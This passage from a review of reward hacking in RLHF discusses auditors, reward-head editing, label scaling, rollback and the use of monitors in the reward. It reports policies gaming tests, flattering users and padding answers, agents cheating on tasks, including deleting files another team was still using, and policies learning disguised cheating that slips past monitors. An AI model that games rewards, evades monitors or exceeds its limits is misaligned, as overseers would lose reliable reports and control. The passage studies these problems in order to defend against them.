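The reward model's activations seem to contain information that is missing from its scores. On 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that it had all scored above 0.85, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21.

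Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on three hacks. In code gaming, a policy writes code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. In sycophancy, it gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and in length bias, it pads its answers. They also retrained a reward model on the hacker's answers, which separates the benefit of the counterexamples from that of the auditor. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

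| Training | Code gaming | Sycophancy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 34.1% | 142 |
| Ordinary reward model | 56.9% | 67.6% | 341 |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 47.6% | 198 |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 32.3% | 43.1% | 184 |
| ARA | 18.4% | 36.4% | 157 |

Adv-RM, which retrains the reward model on the hacker's answers, removed a little under half of the code gaming that reinforcement learning had added, while the auditor removed nearly three quarters. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker result to errors that its two reward models share. The policy trained with the auditor solved 38.4 percent of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 37.1 percent after ordinary training.

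### Whether the auditor is a different kind of defence

Beigi and colleagues attribute the auditor's advantage over retraining to "continuous, real-time gating". But they freeze the auditor during the second stage. R and A are then both fixed functions of the answer, so R · A^γ is too, and the policy is in effect trained against another frozen reward model. If a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, it might get around a frozen auditor in the same way.

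They justify freezing the auditor by arguing that it has already faced a hacker trained to evade it, and that ordinary policy training applies milder pressure. Freezing also keeps the reward stable. The argument about milder pressure is only partly convincing. The policy's learning rate was half the hacker's, but its KL penalty also had half the weight (0.05 against 0.1), which left it freer to move away from its starting point. In the reported runs, true performance kept improving or stayed in step with the reward, but it is unclear how long this would last with more training.

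When Beigi and colleagues trained the hacker on the gated reward itself, the hacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. They interpreted the drop as a sign that the gated reward steers a model toward good answers. But a yield of 0.44 means that the gated reward can still lead a model to exploits, at least while the auditor is learning.

ARA's results are therefore better evidence about how to use counterexamples than about whether detection can replace hardening. The auditor may do better because it has its own parameters and trains repeatedly against a hacker that adapts to it. It also doesn't change how the reward model scores ordinary answers.

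The gate can also favour exploits when scores are negative, because multiplying a negative score by a number below 1 raises it. Suppose a genuine answer and an exploit both score −4, the auditor rates them 0.9 and 0.2, and γ is 2. The genuine answer's gated reward is −3.24 and the exploit's is −0.16. Negative scores can easily occur, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary. Rescaling all scores to be positive would solve the problem. Beigi and colleagues discuss neither negative rewards nor rescaling, and they compare genuine answers with exploits only at scores above 0.85, where the problem cannot arise.

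Auditors also have to detect kinds of exploit they were not trained on. A standard measure of detection is AUC, the probability that an auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, with 0.5 for guessing. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. AUCs were only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between code gaming and the other two hacks. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, whereas one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6 percent. Beigi and colleagues conclude that code gaming needs its own training data, which is much the same limit that critics find in hardened reward models.

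Other detectors have this limit too. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built from eleven public datasets, tests language models as detectors without special training. Their AUC on open-ended answers ranged from 0.817 to 0.962. Fine-tuning raised the average, but the gains were uneven and did not carry over from one type of task to another.

### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the reward model's activations but builds the correction into the model. The last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum, r = w · h, where h is the list of final activations and w, the reward head, is a list of weights. If exploits shift h in a consistent direction, changing w can stop that shift from raising the reward.

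For each kind of hack, HARVE takes pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked answer to the good one. It averages the differences between their activations to get a direction, and does this for the three or four kinds of hack on which the model does worst. The new reward head is

w_new = w − αPw

where P projects onto the space those directions span. With two activations, a head of w = (3, 4) and a hacking direction of (1, 0), setting α = 1 gives (0, 4), and the model ignores the first activation. Setting α = 1.25 gives (−0.75, 4), which penalizes it. The chosen values of α ran from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited models did not merely ignore the signs of hacking but marked answers down for them. The edit needs no retraining, and only 157 pairs were available for finding the directions.

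To test HARVE, Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers covering 13 kinds of hack. For 784 of the pairs, lawyers prepared good answers to legal and compliance questions, and a language model rewrote each with one flaw, such as an invented court case, while keeping its length and structure. The other pairs came from an existing benchmark. Eight unedited reward models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of test pairs. The rate was far lower for some kinds of hack. When the hacked answer had dropped its legal caveats, one model scored the good answer higher only 21 percent of the time.

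On the kinds of hack that HARVE targeted, the eight models' average result rose from 62 to 86 percent. (Liu and colleagues give the average gain as 21.1 percentage points, but their figures for individual models average about 24.) Fine-tuning on the same hacked pairs, mixed with five times as many ordinary ones, reached only 70 percent.

On the other kinds of hack, HARVE raised scores by about 1 point on average and fine-tuning by about 2. Liu and colleagues write that HARVE improved all eight models there, but their table shows three getting worse. The edit is thus very good at removing errors somebody has identified but hardly transfers to the rest of the benchmark. Seven of the eight models also improved on RM-Bench, a separate test that includes programming and mathematics, but this isn't independent evidence of wider transfer because Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench results into account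 when choosing α.

They did not train a policy against an edited reward model. The edit changes the reward head along at most four directions. These models have between 1,024 and 6,144, and training could push a policy toward high scores along any of the others.

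## Whether training needs a robust reward model at all

The exploits that remain after hardening are a serious problem only if training depends on a reward model that is hard to fool. Some researchers argue that designers should expect the policy to fool the reward model and build training methods that still work when it does. Others think ordinary RLHF already works well enough, as long as people keep labelling the policy's newest answers.

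### FAR AI's case for tolerating a fooled overseer

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, 2023) sets out the position of FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Most plans for making an AI system safe use helper systems to train or check it, and a reward model is one of these. Gleave expects helpers to stay exploitable. He rates the risk as high when the main system trains on the helper's scores, because exploiting the helper's errors then earns reward. He rates the risk as low to medium when the helper only audits the main system.

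Gleave knew of no machine-learning system performing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. After nearly a decade of research on image classifiers, one of the best defences could guarantee correct answers on 77.8 percent of test photographs if the attacker made only minute changes. When the changes could be three times as large, though still too small for people to see, the figure fell to 54.6 percent. Greater ability had not solved the problem either. KataGo plays Go better than any human, but an adversary trained with less than 14 percent as much computing power beat it in 97 percent of games.

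He gave a 20 percent chance that researchers solve robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45 percent chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that they never do. "Solved" means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. FAR AI therefore favoured methods few people were working on, ones that still work when the helper is fooled.

Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to hardening. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), from FAR AI, found that adversarially trained language models became more robust as they grew, while models trained only on ordinary data improved little. But attacks still succeed against leading language models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people tried to get past these models' safeguards.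 The contest did not test reward models, but about 2.8 percent of the 5.7 million attempts on language models succeeded, as did 0.3 percent of those against the most resistant model.

### The reply: poor robustness only costs more labels

The main reply to Gleave is that reward models are easy to fool but that this doesn't matter much, because the policy is the product and designers can discard the reward model after training. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the answers that the current policy writes or will soon write.

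Suppose a policy starts padding its answers because padded answers score well. People rate those answers poorly in the next batch they label, and the updated reward model stops rewarding padding. It may still score many other strange answers wrongly, but they do no harm if the policy never produces them. Each batch of labels makes a little more training safe, and the KL penalty keeps the policy from moving too far between batches. On this view, a less robust reward model only needs labels more often. A further argument is that larger models have tended to learn more from each label, and that companies have commercial reasons to continue that trend.

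Gleave agrees that fresh human feedback helps, but he worries that the policy may find exploits faster than people can label them. The policy may then only move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous.

Rafailov and colleagues later found overoptimization in methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. This contradicts the reply's suggestion that such methods would remove the problem altogether.

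### How many labels it might take

The strength of the reply depends on how fast the number of labels grows with the number of possible exploits. If an exploit can combine any of 20 features, such as padding, flattery and false citations, there are about a million combinations. A reward model that learns how each feature affects quality might need only a few labels per feature. One that needs a separate correction for each combination might need a million labels, and then the designer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

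Ordinary RLHF with fresh labels is a mild form of adversarial training. Because deliberate adversarial training has left models open to attack, defenders of the FAR AI position see no reason to expect better from the mild form. But fresh labels only need to correct the reward model's errors near the current policy, which is easier.

The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, in which M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, offers a way to put numbers on the cost. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given answer is suitable for a prompt with probability p, which measures how far comparisons made for one prompt are useful for another. They prove that

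gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof derives two separate limits and takes the lower one.

The derivation of the limit from K starts with a policy that picks answers regardless of their quality, so its picks are average. If the policy moves a distance K from there, a standard inequality from information theory limits its gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

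M limits how good the policy can be because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is average. The policy therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM random draws. The best of n draws from a bell curve grows only as σ√(2 log n), which gives the logarithm in the formula.

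To avoid overoptimization, the KL budget should therefore be roughly log(pM). With p = 1 and constants ignored, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of log(300,000), or about 12.6. This is about the KL divergence of drawing 800,000 answers and keeping the best. Doubling the budget to 25.2 requires squaring the number of comparisons, to 90 billion, and raises the maximum gain by only 41 percent. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of only 8.0.

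In this setting, then, the number of labels grows exponentially with the distance the policy moves. Better generalization between prompts (a higher p) adds a fixed amount to the budget but does not change the exponential growth. The experiments support the formula over only part of this range, because they drew at most 8,192 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.

The theorem does not settle the dispute, though, because it does not cover online feedback. In that setting, the policy moves toward answers that score well and people then label those answers, so the choice of pairs depends on the rewards. The theorem excludes adversarial training for the same reason. Aouad and colleagues leave labels gathered through online feedback to future work.

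Suppose a designer collects 300,000 comparisons for a first round with a budget of 12.6, then starts a second round from the resulting policy and collects another 300,000 on its answers. If the second round worked as well as the first, the two would require 600,000 comparisons rather than 90 billion. The theorem can't confirm this, because it requires a starting policy whose answers are unrelated to quality, and the second round starts from a trained one. It also treats answers as independent, so a label on one padded answer gives no information about other padded answers, whereas real reward models do learn from such similarities.

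The same number of labels may also achieve less in the future than it does today. RLHF now mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has from pretraining. Training a model to outperform every person at a task would take much more reinforcement learning, and so more labels, which are probably slower and more expensive to collect for such tasks.

### Whether a period of bad rewards does lasting harm

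Even if labels are easy to get, they arrive after the policy has earned reward for the exploit. By then, training may have strengthened whatever part of the policy works against the designer's wishes. Training on the labels might remove that part, or it might teach the policy to hide the behaviour better, in which case poor robustness has done damage that later labels can't repair.

Supporters of online feedback think this is unlikely, because a policy that picks up one odd exploit, loses it and picks up another has little reason to learn anything general about deceiving people. Defenders of the FAR AI position are themselves unsure, and say they would worry about exploitable overseers even if a policy's history had no lasting effect on it.

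Some evidence suggests that cheating can carry over from one task to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". But the agents had only read about the cheats in a shared record and were not trained on rewards, so the experiments are weak evidence about how a period of bad rewards affects a policy.

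A remedy is to undo the training that rewarded the exploit:

1. Save a checkpoint of the policy.
2. Train the policy against the current reward model for a while.
3. Have people label the answers it now writes.
4. Update the reward model with those labels.
5. Return the policy to the checkpoint and train it again, this time against the updated reward model.
6. Once people approve of the answers, save a new checkpoint and move on.

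If the labels are right, the policy that the designer keeps has never earned reward for an exploit that people caught. The reward model still has errors, but it only has to stop rewarding each exploit once people have caught it. The designer can also compare the policies from before and after an update, since a large difference between them may indicate an exploit.

The scheme still needs counterexamples. The discarded policy finds them, as the adversary does in Adv-RM, but here people label them. Discarding two full runs and keeping the third would take three times the computing power of ordinary training, the same as two rounds of Adv-RM, and would also require the human labels.

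Rollback is worth the extra computing power only if bad rewards cause harm that lasts after they are corrected, which is disputed. If they do, rollback offers protection that extra labels alone can't. However, repeating the training until people approve gives the policy several chances to produce answers that fool them.

### When the human judge is wrong

Hardening, online feedback and rollback all need correct labels. If an exploit fools the person labeling it as well as the reward model, the label is wrong, and training on it teaches the reward model to score the exploit even higher. In early experiments with human feedback, a simulated robot fooled the judges by learning to look as if it was grasping an object. More labels of the same kind would not have helped, because the judges would have made the same mistake each time.

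Supporters of online feedback accept this point. They say that online feedback requires people who are hard to fool, and they regard this as a separate problem from making reward models robust. It is separate, but it becomes more important as reward models improve. Once a policy can no longer exploit the reward model's own errors, the remaining errors it can exploit are those the reward model learned from human judges.

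One response is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too complex for them to check alone. In debate, for instance, two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Gleave points out that such methods can protect the person from being tricked, but not when an answer fools both the person and the assistant. A more modest aim is an overseer that abstains on strange answers and passes them on for a slower check. That is easier than scoring every strange answer correctly, but the overseer still has to recognize which answers are strange, and the detectors discussed in the previous section did this poorly for kinds of exploit missing from their training data.

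Another approach is to design tasks so that detecting reward hacks doesn't require a judge. Efroni (2026) notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at spotting them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants known hacks in computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Planted hacks could also supply reliably labelled counterexamples for a reward model, but only of the kinds somebody thought to plant.

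### Exploits in programs and tests

Hardening a reward model also does nothing to stop exploits outside it. The first section described agents that tamper with the sensors or code behind a reward. Even without tampering, a policy can exploit the ordinary programs that supply much of the reward in current training, such as tests that check whether code works. If the speed tests for a calculation use only three input sizes, a policy can write code that is fast for those sizes and slow for all others.

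The designer can add more sizes, which is the same idea as adding counterexamples to a reward model's training data. But a test catches only what it was written to catch, whereas a reward model trained on one cheat may also detect similar ones.

Leading models exploit such checks. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anything their teammates had produced.

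Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8 percent for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

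The best models rarely cheat in these scenarios, so current training doesn't inevitably produce agents that cheat often. But these figures measure finished agents rather than reward models, and we can't tell from them which training methods produced the low rates.

### Adding monitors to the reward

A natural remedy for a crude test is to add a learned monitor that checks the agent's work, or its written reasoning, and removes reward when it detects cheating. The objection is that the test and the monitor together form a new reward function, which the policy will also exploit. As policies improve and tasks get longer, there are more ways to cheat, and designers who patch them one by one will fall behind.

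A simple model helps to test this argument. Suppose that passing the test earns 1 and that cheating always passes. Honest work passes with probability q. The monitor flags cheating with probability d and honest work with probability f, and each flag costs c. Cheating earns more on average when

1 − cd > q − cf

If the monitor never flags honest work (f = 0), it must catch at least (1 − q)/c of the cheating for honest work to earn as much reward as cheating. The table gives this share for some illustrative values.

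| Chance that honest work passes | Flag costs 1 | Flag costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% |

The objection is right that the monitor becomes a target of optimization. It has to catch the required share of every kind of cheating the policy can find, so a high average catch rate isn't enough. Suppose that a pass adds 1 to the reward and a flag subtracts 1, that honest work passes 30 percent of the time and cheating always passes, and that the monitor catches 90 percent of familiar cheats but only 30 percent of a disguised version. The average reward is then 0.1 for familiar cheating, 0.3 for honest work and 0.7 for disguised cheating, so training favours disguised cheating.

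But an imperfect monitor is still enough when honest work usually succeeds or when a flag carries a large penalty, although a large penalty also hurts honest work that the monitor flags by mistake. When Beigi and colleagues made the auditor part of the reward, code gaming still fell sharply.

Impossible tasks are dangerous because cheating is the only way to get any reward on them, as the bottom row of the table shows. Designers can change this by letting the agent report that a task is impossible and rewarding correct reports. A reward of 0.3 for a correct report would lower the figures in the bottom row to 70 and 35 percent, the same as for a task that an honest attempt passes 30 percent of the time.

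A deeper version of the objection is that the monitor learns what people want from a limited supply of human judgements, while the policy can get as many scores from the monitor as the designer has computing power for. Training the monitor against the policy lets both improve, but somebody still has to decide the ambiguous cases, and this probably does set a limit in the long run. Current systems seem to be far from that limit, because many of their cheats are not ambiguous. For example, nobody needs new human labels to know that an agent shouldn't delete files another team is using, so a monitor that reads the record of the agent's actions has a good chance of catching the deletion.

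Designers can also keep the monitor out of the reward and use it only to audit, so that training doesn't directly reward the policy for fooling it. Gleave warns that some pressure to fool the monitor remains if designers use the audit to decide when to stop a run or change its settings. A designer who keeps adjusting and rerunning training until the monitor finds no cheating may end up with a policy whose cheating the monitor can't detect.
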